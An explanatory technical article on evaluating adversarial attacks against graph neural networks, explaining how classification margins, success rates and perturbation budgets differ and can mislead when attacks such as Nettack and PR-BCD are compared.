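# Classification margins, worst cases and perturbation budgets in comparing adversarial attacks on graph models

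## What does it mean to attack a graph model, and how is success counted?

An adversarial attack on a graph model is a small, deliberate change to a graph that makes the model misclassify some of its nodes. The attacker might add or delete a few edges, or alter some of the data attached to a node. Some attackers are real, and Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of fraudsters who create fake connections to disguise themselves from credit-scoring systems. Even where nobody is cheating, an attack gives an idea of how badly a model can do on slightly corrupted data.

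Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented the first study of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks. Many other methods followed, often reporting gains over earlier ones under their own test conditions. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran six published attacks and a simple baseline under one protocol. They found that the choice of nodes to attack and the way the attacked model is trained can completely distort the comparison.

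### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. A common test case is Cora, a citation network. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a version whose nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each node has a label, which is one of seven subject classes, and a list of features, which are zeros and ones that record which words appear in the paper.

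In node classification, a model learns from the labels of a few nodes and predicts the rest. Ngo and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes, tune on another 10% and test on the remaining 80%. The test nodes are in the graph during training, with only their labels hidden.

A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a paper's class from the paper's own words and from those of the papers linked to it. The standard version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. With two layers it computes

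$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A} X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\right).$$

Here $X$ holds the features, $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. The softmax turns the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. The entry of $\hat{A}$ for two linked papers $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is the degree plus one, because each paper also counts as its own neighbour. The second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ brings in the neighbours' neighbours.

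An attacker may target edges because adding just one can substantially change the input to a node with few links. Suppose a paper has three links and someone adds a fourth, to a paper on another subject. If the neighbours all have similar degrees, the new neighbour supplies about a fifth of what the first layer combines for that paper. For a paper that already has 99 links, it supplies about one percent.

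### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $A$ for the table of existing edges (the adjacency matrix) and $A'$ for the altered one. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, state an attack on the edges as

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)\quad\text{such that } A' \text{ differs from } A \text{ in at most } \Delta \text{ edges},$$

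where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $\Delta$ is the perturbation budget, which papers count in several different ways. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the predictions get worse. For a single target node, Zügner and colleagues maximise the log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the true class, which is the classification margin with its sign reversed.

Nobody solves this problem exactly on a graph of substantial size. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are roughly $5\times10^{30}$ ways to flip five of them. Even if every change must touch the target paper, there are about $10^{15}$. All the attacks below are therefore approximate, and when one fails to change a node's predicted class, another set of changes within the budget might still do so.

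Attacks on graph models can be local or global. A local attack targets a single node with its own perturbation budget, so an experiment with 50 targets produces 50 different altered graphs. A global attack produces one altered graph, under one shared budget, that is meant to make as many predictions wrong as possible.

Attacks also differ in when the graph is changed. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained, and only its input graph at prediction time changes. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the altered graph, so $\theta$ itself depends on $A'$ and the attacker must solve one optimisation problem nested inside another. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) covers both with a single formula, in which the only difference is whether the training loss uses the clean graph or the altered one. Günnemann considers poisoning the more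 natural case when the test nodes are present during training, as they are in Cora.

Many poisoning results are obtained without solving the nested problem. Ngo and colleagues compute one altered graph per target and score it twice, first with the model trained beforehand and then with a model retrained on the altered graph. When the Nettack attack changed one edge, the share of misclassified targets rose from 27.76% without retraining to 32.48% with it, averaged over three citation networks and four models, although Zügner and colleagues had described poisoning as the harder setting for an attacker. Part of the rise may be retraining noise, since a model can classify a node near the boundary between two classes differently after retraining, even on an unchanged graph.

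A direct attack changes the target's own edges or features. An attacker without access to the target can use an indirect or "influencer" attack, which works only through other nodes and is much less effective. On a Cora variant, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget of the target's degree plus two. A GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph, 1% after a direct attack and 67% after an attack through five of the target's neighbours.

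Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker computes the changes on the victim model itself, the one whose predictions are scored. Geisler and colleagues prefer this setting because it comes closest to a worst case. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model and computes the changes on that. These changes often carry over to the victim model, but not reliably. Zügner and colleagues computed Nettack's changes on a simplified GCN and then tried other models on the altered Cora graphs. DeepWalk, a method that learns from random walks and ignores features, classified 2% of the targets correctly, and a column network, another kind of GNN, classified 17% correctly. On a network of political blogs, the column network still classified 47% correctly.

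### The attacks

Random edge insertion is the usual baseline. Zügner and colleagues' version repeatedly picks a random node of a different class and links it to the target. Ngo and colleagues' baseline, L¹D-RND, is slightly less random. It chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge. If adding, it links the target to the highest-degree node in a random sample. If removing, it cuts the edge to the sampled neighbour with the largest total of feature values around it.

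The fast gradient attack (FGA) of Chen and colleagues trains a GCN and computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to every possible edge. It adds or removes the edge with the largest gradient whose sign allows the change, then recomputes the gradients before the next change. The term "one-step attack" therefore describes each edge change, not the whole procedure. Zügner and colleagues tested a close relative called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They noted a weakness of using gradients this way, which is that a gradient describes a tiny change, whereas an edge is either present or absent. They found that the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign.

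Nettack avoids that problem. It removes the nonlinearity $\sigma$ from the GCN, which makes it fast to compute exactly how much each candidate edge would change the surrogate's scores for the target. It then makes the best change, updates the graph and repeats until the budget runs out. The original version can also alter features, and it rejects changes that would noticeably change the graph's degree distribution or combine words that do not normally occur together.

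Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues brought to graphs in 2019, considers all possible edge flips at once. It assigns each flip a probability, then takes gradient steps that increase the probabilities of flips that raise the loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) describes a projection after each step that brings the probabilities back within the budget and the range from 0 to 1. At the end, the attack samples edge flips from these probabilities.

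PGD must store a number for every pair of nodes, which becomes impractical on large graphs. Geisler and colleagues' PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) works on one random block of pairs at a time, keeping the promising pairs and replacing the rest with new random ones. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) also describes a final step in which the attack draws several samples and returns the best. Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD as a local attack on a graph of 111 million nodes.

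SGA is also designed for large graphs, but it searches only a small subgraph around the target. Its surrogate is SGC, a simplified GCN. Geisler and colleagues note that a two-layer SGC is the same model as Nettack's surrogate. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, only SGA, PR-BCD and L¹D-RND finished running on a citation graph of 169,343 papers within the 120-hour limit.

Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits them with the first attack meant to reduce a model's overall performance instead of changing the prediction for a chosen node. Metattack tackles the nested problem directly by treating the graph's edges as settings of the training procedure. It computes how changing each edge would affect the loss after training, then flips the most damaging one.

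GOttack, from 2025, is the newest of the group. It sorts nodes by their "orbits", roughly the structural positions they occupy in small subgraphs, and uses this to narrow down the candidates. Ngo and colleagues describe it in one place as exploiting gradient-based models and in another as working without gradients. According to their breakdown of running times, it scores a filtered set of edges with a surrogate model's loss, which would make it something like Nettack with fewer candidates. On Cora, with one edge change per target, it attacked 50 targets in about 8 seconds, while Nettack took about 20.

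### Counting successes

The success rate, or misclassification rate, is the share of target nodes that the victim misclassifies after the attack. For a set of targets $T$ with true labels $y_v$ and predictions $\hat y_v$,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_v \neq y_v],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Adversarial accuracy is the share still classified correctly, so over the same nodes the two add up to one. A reader has to check which of them a table lists. Zügner and colleagues give the share still correct, where lower numbers favour the attacker, and Ngo and colleagues give the misclassification rate. The latter's pseudocode muddles this by adding 1 for each correct prediction and calling the average a success rate, though their text and tables report misclassifications.

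The measured success rate also depends on which nodes are in $T$. Ngo and colleagues include only nodes that the victim classifies correctly on the clean graph, so in the evasion setting the attack causes every error. Zügner and colleagues chose nodes that their surrogate had classified correctly. The GCN victim already misclassified 10% of those nodes on the clean Cora graph, so the 99% it misclassified after Nettack should be compared with that 10%.

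Either way, each target is counted as flipped or not flipped. This count doesn't measure how far each node's classification margin moved, how hard the hardest nodes were to flip, or how much of the perturbation budget the attack used.

Ngo and colleagues tested attacks on a GCN on Cora, with one edge change and no retraining. Nettack's success rate was 29.60% and PGD's was 29.33%. Each figure averages 50 targets over five data splits and three training runs, or 750 outcomes, so Nettack flipped 222 predictions and PGD flipped 220. The rates don't show how close the other 530 or so predictions came to flipping. With two classes, an attack that lowers the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.51 has nearly succeeded, and one that lowers it to 0.94 has done almost nothing, but both count as failures. Among the successes, a node at 0.49 counts the same as a node at 0.02, although retraining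 the model might well undo the first flip.

The average can also hide an attack's weakness on particular nodes. On the political blogs network, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 edge changes per target against a GCN. The direct version of FGA flipped 85.74% of randomly chosen targets, and Nettack flipped 82.97%. On the 40 blogs with the most links, FGA flipped 45% and Nettack 10%.

The success rate also does not show how much of the budget an attack needed. Chen and colleagues report a 100% success rate on Cora, again against a GCN and with up to 20 changes allowed, both for FGA restricted to the target's own edges and for FGA free to change any edge. The restricted version needed 3.21 changes per target on average, and the free version needed 2.54.

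## What is the classification margin?

A node's classification margin is the score that a model gives to the node's true class minus the highest score it gives to any other class. For a node $v$ with true class $y$ and a score $s_{v,c}$ for each class $c$,

$$M_v = s_{v,y}-\max_{c\neq y}s_{v,c}.$$

The model classifies a node correctly if the margin is positive, while a negative margin means that another class has the highest score. Suppose a GCN gives a Cora paper a probability of 0.60 for its true subject, 0.25 for the runner-up and 0.15 for the other five subjects together. The margin is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. An attack that changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 lowers the margin to 0.05.

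Anyone who has the margins can compute the success rate from them, by counting the share of targets below zero.

### The margins in Nettack

Zügner and colleagues used a margin both to choose Nettack's changes and to plot the results, but the two margins are different numbers.

The raw scores of Nettack's surrogate are $\hat A^2XW$. For a target $v$, Nettack looks for the change that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}},$$

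where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's class before the attack. This is the reversed log-probability margin from the attacker's goal, written in logits. The two are equal. The softmax gives class $c$ the log-probability

$$\ln p_c=z_c-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where $z_c$ is the logit. The sum is the same for every class of a given node, so it cancels when one class is subtracted from another. Nettack can therefore skip the softmax altogether. The cancellation also gives the logit margin a simple meaning, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the true class is than the runner-up. A logit margin of 2 means about 7.4 times more probable.

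Zügner and colleagues plot the classification margin, which is the probability the victim model assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any wrong class. Each dot in the plots is one target.

The surrogate's margin can become negative before the victim's does, or even if the victim's never does. When Nettack could change both edges and features on the Cora variant, the surrogate's average margin became negative after about three changes, but this figure doesn't measure the victim's margin.

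### Versions of the margin

Later work kept the name but varied the definition. Geisler and colleagues define the margin on probabilities. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, distinguish a logit margin from a probability margin, which they compute after the softmax. Ngo and colleagues refer only to the model's "output score", though they say the model predicts a probability for each class. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, apply the same formula to raw outputs when classifying whole graphs. They also use the worst-case margin, which is the margin's lowest value over all the altered graphs they allow.

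The margin function in DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, exponentiates its inputs and then subtracts, which gives the probability margin when the inputs are log-probabilities. If a user passes raw logits of 2 and 0 instead, it returns $e^2-e^0\approx6.4$, which is neither the logit margin (2) nor the probability margin (0.76). The sign is still right, so the success rate would look normal and the user could easily miss the mistake.

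Another choice is which label's score to subtract from. In Nettack's formal statement, $c_{\text{old}}$ may be "predicted or using some ground truth", while the plots use the true label. The two versions of the margin are the same for a node that the model classified correctly on the clean graph, but they can have opposite signs for a node that it misclassified. If an attack moves the prediction from a wrong class to the true one, the margin based on the original prediction becomes negative, which looks like a success, while the margin based on the true label becomes positive.

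For poisoning attacks, the margin also depends on which trained model is used to compute it. Zügner and colleagues averaged over 10 retrained models. Averaging reduces the noise from retraining, but the average can have a different sign from most of the individual margins. For example, if six models classify a node correctly with margins of 0.1 and four misclassify it with margins of −0.9, the average margin is −0.3.

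Attack losses usually reverse the margin's sign, because the attacker wants to maximise the loss. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*, an implementation of PR-BCD in a library for GNNs, subtracts the true class's score from the best wrong one. It can compute this difference from raw scores or from probabilities (the default), or take the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in log-probabilities. An example script for the library, in a copy distributed by Debian, negates the loss to recover the ordinary margin. A value of 0.3 therefore means a wrong prediction if it comes from the loss function, but a correct one if it comes from DeepRobust's margin function.

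Formulas in papers also need checking. Read literally, the tanh loss in Geisler and colleagues' appendix compares the true class with the least likely class. Their main text and the PyTorch Geometric code both use the most likely wrong class, which is surely what they meant.

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the classification margin differently, as the true class's probability after the attack minus its probability before. This doesn't involve the other classes, so zero no longer separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. For example, if a node's three class probabilities, with the true class first, go from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, this margin is −0.40 but the prediction is still correct. If another node's go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, the margin is only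 −0.10 but the prediction becomes wrong.

### From logits to probabilities

With two classes, the probability margin depends only on the logit margin $m=z_1-z_2$, where class 1 is the true one. The softmax gives

$$p_1-p_2=\frac{e^{z_1}-e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{(z_1+z_2)/2}$ turns this into

$$p_1-p_2=\frac{e^{m/2}-e^{-m/2}}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}}=\tanh\left(\frac m2\right).$$

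The hyperbolic tangent is steep around zero and almost flat at both ends, where it approaches −1 and 1. An attack that lowers a logit margin from 6 to 4 therefore changes the probability margin only from 0.995 to 0.964, while one that lowers it from 1 to −1 changes the probability margin from 0.46 to −0.46. Probability margins make an attack's progress on confidently classified nodes look very small, even when the attack has moved the logit margin a third of the way to the decision boundary.

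With more than two classes, the other classes take a share of the probability. If $c$ is the runner-up, then

$$p_y-p_c=(p_y+p_c)\tanh\left(\frac m2\right).$$

Two nodes with the same logit margin can have different probability margins. A logit margin of 2 gives a probability margin of 0.76 with two classes, but only 0.48 with Cora's seven classes if the true class has a logit of 2 and the other six have 0. The two margins can also rank nodes differently. A node with a logit margin of 1.5 and only one other class with a non-negligible probability has a probability margin of about 0.64, so it looks safer than the seven-class node by probability margin but less safe by logit margin.

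### Why a margin is not a number of edges

How far one edge moves a node's margin depends on the node, so the margin alone does not measure how many edges an attacker must change to flip the node's classification. The reason can be seen in a toy two-class model that computes the target's logit margin as the plain average of contributions from the target and its neighbours.

Suppose the target and its three neighbours each contribute +2, so the margin, which is the average, is 2. If the attacker adds an edge to a node that contributes −6, the margin falls to $(8-6)/5=0.4$. A second such edge lowers it to $(8-12)/6\approx-0.67$, and the prediction flips.

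If the target instead has nine neighbours, all ten nodes again contribute +2 and the margin is again 2. Adding the same kind of edge one at a time lowers the margin to 1.27, 0.67, 0.15 and finally −0.29, so the attacker needs four edges. That is twice as many as for the previous target, even though both had the same margin on the clean graph.

In general, if $n$ nodes each contribute $a$ and each new neighbour contributes $-b$, the margin after $k$ additions is

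$$\frac{na-kb}{n+k},$$

which is negative once $k>na/b$. The number of edges depends on the product of the margin $a$ and the neighbourhood size $n$. A larger margin can thus go with a smaller number of edges. A target with one neighbour, where both nodes contribute +5, starts with a margin of 5 and flips after two additions.

Extrapolating from the first few edges doesn't work well either. In the nine-neighbour case, the first edge lowers the margin by 0.73 and leaves 1.27, which suggests that two more edges would be enough. Three more are needed, because each new neighbour dilutes the effect of the next one.

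In a real GCN, a new neighbour's weight also depends on how many links that neighbour has. If the target has four links after the addition, a new neighbour with one link gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\cdot2}\approx0.32$ in each layer, and one with 49 links gets $1/\sqrt{5\cdot50}\approx0.06$. Fang and colleagues argue from these weights that targets with few links are easier to attack, and that new neighbours with few links do more damage. Their argument assumes a one-layer GCN in which every added link carries equally harmful information, but in practice the new neighbour's content matters too.

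Experiments partly support this. Zügner and colleagues gave targets with more links a larger budget because they had found such nodes harder to attack. Even with the larger budget, 5% of the targets with more than 100 links were still classified correctly after Nettack, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five. But the model had also been more accurate on the well-connected nodes before the attack (100% against 88%), so larger initial margins may explain part of the difference.

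In one of their proofs, Geisler and colleagues assume that the budget needed to flip a node depends only on its margin. They call this a simplification and note that an actual attack still accounts for other influences, such as degree. They also give a weaker and more plausible version, in which the relation holds only on average. Among nodes with similar neighbourhoods, a smaller margin probably means that fewer edges are needed, but finding out how many requires searching for the node's minimum budget directly.

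### Confidence and comparisons between models

Multiplying the last weight matrix of a GCN by 3 triples every logit but keeps the classes in the same order, so every prediction stays the same on every graph, clean or altered. In an evasion attack, any given set of edge changes therefore succeeds against both the original and the scaled model or against neither. The margins differ, however, and for the target with three neighbours they are as follows.

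| Edges added | Logit margin | Probability margin | Logit margin, logits × 3 | Probability margin, logits × 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 6.00 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.32 | −2.00 | −0.76 |

The two models are equally robust, but a reader who saw only one row might think otherwise. The second model appears to resist the attack better in the row for one edge, and the first appears to resist it better in the row for two edges.

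Trained models can easily differ in the scale of their logits. Once a model classifies its training nodes correctly, scaling up its logits is usually enough to reduce the training loss further, so the final scale depends on when training stops and how strongly large weights are penalised.

Margins are a sound way to compare attacks on the same trained model and the same targets. Across different models, a gap in margins may reflect robustness, confidence or both. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) compares a GCN with and without a defence, and reports both margins and accuracy. In one of the Nettack experiments, the average margin was −0.84 without the defence and 0.24 with it, and accuracy on the attacked nodes was 2.5% and 60% respectively. The accuracy figures show that the defence helped against this attack. The gap of 1.08 between the margins is harder to interpret, because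 it would change if either model became more or less confident, even if every prediction stayed the same.

When two poisoning attacks are compared, the victim model trains separately on each altered graph, so the margins come from different trained models whose confidence scales may differ. The scales are probably close when the attacks change only a handful of edges per target, but they may not be after a global attack that changes several percent of all edges.

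### Possible remedies

An evaluation can report how far each margin fell instead of its final value, as *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) does. This helps when the targets differ, since a margin that fell from 0.9 to 0.1 changed much more than one that fell from 0.2 to 0.1. If two attacks are tested on the same model and targets, however, ranking them by average fall gives the same order as ranking them by average final margin, because the clean margins are the same for both.

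The fall in the margin also depends on the model's confidence. In the table above, one edge lowers the probability margin by 0.56 in the original model and by 0.46 in the rescaled one. After two edges, the falls are 1.08 and 1.76. Dividing the attacked margin by the clean margin works better, if both are in logits. After one edge, 20% of the clean logit margin is left in both models, whereas 26% of the probability margin is left in the original model and 54% in the rescaled one. The ratio also becomes erratic for nodes that start near the boundary. A node whose margin goes from 0.01 to −0.5 would have a ratio of −50, which could dominate an average.

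Ranks avoid the problem of scale. One can order the targets by margin within each model, or record which attack left each target with the lower margin. If the margins are in logits, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't affect either ranking. With more than two classes, it can change rankings based on probability margins. In the earlier comparison, one node had six equal rivals and a logit margin of 2, and the other had one serious rival and a logit margin of 1.5. Their probability margins are 0.48 and 0.64. Tripling the logits changes these to 0.983 and 0.978, which reverses the order. Ranks also discard the size of the differences and the location of zero, so they should be reported with a success rate.

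Calibration is meant to put the models on a common scale. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it predicts with 80% confidence. A common way to calibrate a trained model is to divide all its logits by one number, chosen to make the true labels of some held-out nodes as probable as possible. If two models' logits differ only by a factor of 3, so do the chosen numbers, and the margins agree exactly after the division. Real models differ in other ways too, and a single number can't correct a model that is overconfident about some nodes and underconfident about others.

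The correction also comes from the clean graph, and an attack may change how confidence relates to accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) presents attacks that target calibration by changing edges. Anyone comparing calibrated margins across models would therefore also need to check the calibration on attacked graphs.

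## What does the spread of margins show that a success rate hides?

A success rate depends only on the sign of each target's margin. Two local attacks can have the same success rate even if one leaves its targets just past the decision boundary and the other leaves them far beyond it.

### Nettack's table and margin plots

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on the Cora variant (2,810 papers), on Citeseer, another citation network (2,110 papers), and on the political blogs (1,222 blogs). They used five random splits of each network. In each split they trained the surrogate, picked 40 test nodes that it classified correctly, half of them for their extreme margins, and attacked each one separately with a budget of its degree plus two. They then retrained the victim model ten times per attack. The table lists the share of targets that the victims still classified correctly, so lower numbers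 mean a stronger attack. | Network and victim model | Clean graph | Nettack | Gradient (FGSM) | Random insertion | Indirect Nettack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora, column network | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer, column network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
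| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Blogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Blogs, column network | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Blogs, DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Nettack has the lowest number in every row. The gradient attack comes close to it on the citation networks but does worse than random insertion against two of the three models on the blogs. Oddly, DeepWalk classified 63% of the targeted blogs correctly on the clean graph and 91% after the indirect attack, and the paper doesn't explain why accuracy rose.

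For Cora, the paper also plots each target's classification margin as a dot. Random insertion (0.61) and indirect Nettack (0.67) have similar scores against the GCN in the table. The dots show whether the surviving targets ended up just above zero, where another edge or two might flip them, or close to 1, where the attack had hardly any effect. They also show how far below zero Nettack and the gradient attack pushed the targets, which the scores of 0.01 and 0.03 don't measure. The clean graph's column of dots is needed for comparison because the targets were picked partly for extreme margins, so their margins were already spread out before any attack.

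Each dot averages the margins of ten retrained models, while the percentages probably count each model separately. In their conference slides, Zügner and colleagues give the share still correct after the gradient attack as 2.7%. With 40 targets in each of five splits, that would be 5.4 of 200 targets, which isn't a whole number, but it matches 54 of 2,000 models. The share of dots below zero can therefore differ a little from the success rate.

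### Two attacks that each flip seven of ten targets

Suppose attacks A and B have the same ten targets and the same victim model, and leave these probability margins:

| Attack | Flipped targets | Surviving targets |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05, −0.04, −0.06, −0.03, −0.05, −0.02, −0.04 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 |
| B | −0.90, −0.85, −0.88, −0.80, −0.92, −0.75, −0.83 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.03 |

Both success rates are 70%, but the mean margin is 0.238 for A and −0.58 for B. A's mean is positive even though the model misclassifies most of the targets, because seven margins are around −0.04 and three are around 0.89, with none near the mean.

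The median margin is −0.035 for A and −0.815 for B. The median describes a typical target but does not reflect how large the survivors' margins are. A's median would be the same if its three survivors had margins of 0.01. The largest remaining margin (0.92 for A and 0.06 for B) reflects the size of a survivor's margin, but it depends on only one node.

A and B are easy to compare because B is better in every respect. The comparison is harder if they swap their margins on the surviving targets. This gives attack C, with A's margins on the flipped targets and B's on the surviving ones, and attack D, with B's margins on the flipped targets and A's on the surviving ones. All four attacks flip seven targets.

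| Attack | Mean | Median | Largest margin | Flips if every margin falls by 0.1 | Expected flips after noisy retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.238 | −0.035 | 0.92 | 7 | 4.6 |
| B | −0.580 | −0.815 | 0.06 | 10 | 8.0 |
| C | −0.016 | −0.035 | 0.06 | 10 | 5.6 |
| D | −0.326 | −0.815 | 0.92 | 7 | 7.0 |

The last column assumes that retraining adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin. A loses 2.4 of its seven flips on average, while B keeps all of its own and gains one from the near misses. D has a lower mean than C and its flips are more secure, but C, unlike D, would flip all ten targets if it were slightly stronger. Someone who ranked the attacks by mean margin would choose D without noticing this.

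### How to read a cumulative plot

A cumulative plot shows all the margins at once. For a set of targets $T$, its height at $m$ is the share of targets with a margin of $m$ or less:

$$F(m)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\mathbf 1[M_v\le m].$$

Each curve's height at zero is the attack's success rate, apart from exact ties. A's curve stays at 0 until −0.06, climbs to 0.7 by −0.02, stays flat until 0.85 and reaches 1 at 0.92. B's curve climbs to 0.7 between −0.92 and −0.75, stays flat until 0.03 and reaches 1 at 0.06. Both curves are at 0.7 around zero.

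The steeper the curve is near zero, the more a small shift in the margins would change the success rate. In A, the curve climbs steeply just to the left of zero, so many flips barely succeeded and retraining may undo them. In B, it climbs steeply just to the right, so many attacks narrowly failed. D's curve is flat from −0.75 to 0.85, so small shifts in the margins would not change its success rate.

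A higher curve means lower margins and a stronger attack. B's curve is never below A's, and the area between them, 0.818, equals the difference between their mean margins. The curves of C and D cross, so which attack is better depends on whether secure flips or near misses matter more. Curves for different victim models can be compared directly only at a margin of zero, because elsewhere their height also depends on how confident each model is.

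A cumulative plot doesn't show which margin belongs to which target. Two attacks that each flip seven of ten targets could have as few as four of those targets in common. A scatter plot of each target's margin under one attack against its margin under the other would show the overlap.

### Two clusters behind a published average

Papers that report margins often give only a mean and a standard deviation. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* reports both for 40 targets after retraining, along with the accuracy on those targets. Its attack, IG-JSMA, averages the gradient along a path between an edge being absent and being present, instead of taking the gradient at one end.

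On Cora without a defence, the margins were −0.897 ± 0.114 after IG-JSMA and −0.839 ± 0.343 after Nettack. The paper describes its own attack, IG-JSMA, as more stable because the margins vary less. But the accuracy column shows that one of the 40 targets was still classified correctly after Nettack, and none were after IG-JSMA. If that target had a margin close to 1, it would account for about three quarters of the variance in Nettack's margins. The other 39 margins might then be nearly as tightly grouped as those after IG-JSMA.

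The paper's defence deletes edges between papers with no words in common. With this defence, Nettack's margins were 0.242 ± 0.728 and the GCN classified 24 of the 40 targets correctly. A distribution between −1 and 1 with only one peak can't have a standard deviation above two thirds, so these margins very probably form two clusters. For example, 24 targets at 0.84 and 16 at −0.65 would give almost exactly these figures. As with attack A, probably no target has a margin near the mean.

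The paper concludes from the increased margins that the defended model is much less confident in its remaining mistakes, but the mean would rise anyway because most of the targets are now correct. The published mean and standard deviation also limit how close to zero the margins of those mistakes can be on average. They imply an average squared margin of about 0.58. Because margins lie between −1 and 1, a square is never larger than the absolute value, so the average absolute margin is at least 0.58 too. The mean margin is only 0.24, so negative margins must contribute at least (0.58 − 0.24)/2 = 0.17 to the average absolute margin. Spread over the 16 misclassified targets, that is an average margin of about −0.4 or lower, so the model may have become less confident in its mistakes, but on average it was not close to undecided about them.

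### Does a deeper flip last longer?

A target with a margin of −0.9 should presumably stay misclassified after retraining more often than one at −0.05, and the noise calculation above assumes this. A direct test would record each flipped target's margin before retraining and count how many retrained models still misclassify it. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test, although Zügner and colleagues plotted margins with and without retraining and could probably have done it with the same data.

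The available measurements are mostly success rates, which retraining can raise or lower. Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD against a GCN on Cora with a budget of half the target's degree, and the success rate rose from 65% to 79% when they retrained the model on the altered graphs. On the citation graph of 169,343 papers, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, retraining lowered the rate from 92% to 82%, so it must have undone at least a tenth of the attacks.

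Retraining the model can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Citeseer with one edge change, Ngo and colleagues found that PR-BCD flipped 34.53% of a GCN's predictions before retraining and 34.27% after, while Nettack went from 28.13% to 36.40%. Out of 750 predictions, PR-BCD's flips fell from 259 to 257. Retraining may have undone two flips, or it could have undone 50 and produced 48 new ones. Many such changes would be more likely if many of PR-BCD's targets had margins close to zero, but the success rates don't show whether they did.

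*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* comes closest to testing depth, by comparing whole attacks. On Cora, IG-JSMA had the deepest average margin of the four attacks without a defence. With the defence, the GCN correctly classified 75% of IG-JSMA's targets and 60% of Nettack's, so the deeper attack did worse. On Citeseer, the mean margins were −0.876 for IG-JSMA and −0.787 for Nettack, and the defended accuracies were 80% and 77.5%, a difference of one target. This evidence is weak because it covers four attacks with 40 targets per network and compares averages instead of individual nodes.

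In a clearer example from the same paper, a GCN retrained after a Nettack attack misclassified a single target with a confidence of 0.998, close to the maximum. The experimenters then trained a GCN that could learn its own edge weights, starting from the same altered graph. This GCN learned low weights for most of the edges between papers with little in common, and it classified the target correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

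A strongly negative margin probably helps a flipped prediction persist despite the small random differences between training runs. It helps much less against a model that discounts the added edges, because those edges produced the negative margin. It also helps much less when the attack is transferred to a different kind of model, which may weigh the new neighbours differently.

### When a deeper flip is worth nothing

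An evasion attacker who knows a fixed model exactly and only needs a wrong prediction gains nothing by pushing a margin from −0.05 to −0.90. Any changes made after the prediction flips are wasted, and they make the attack easier to notice.

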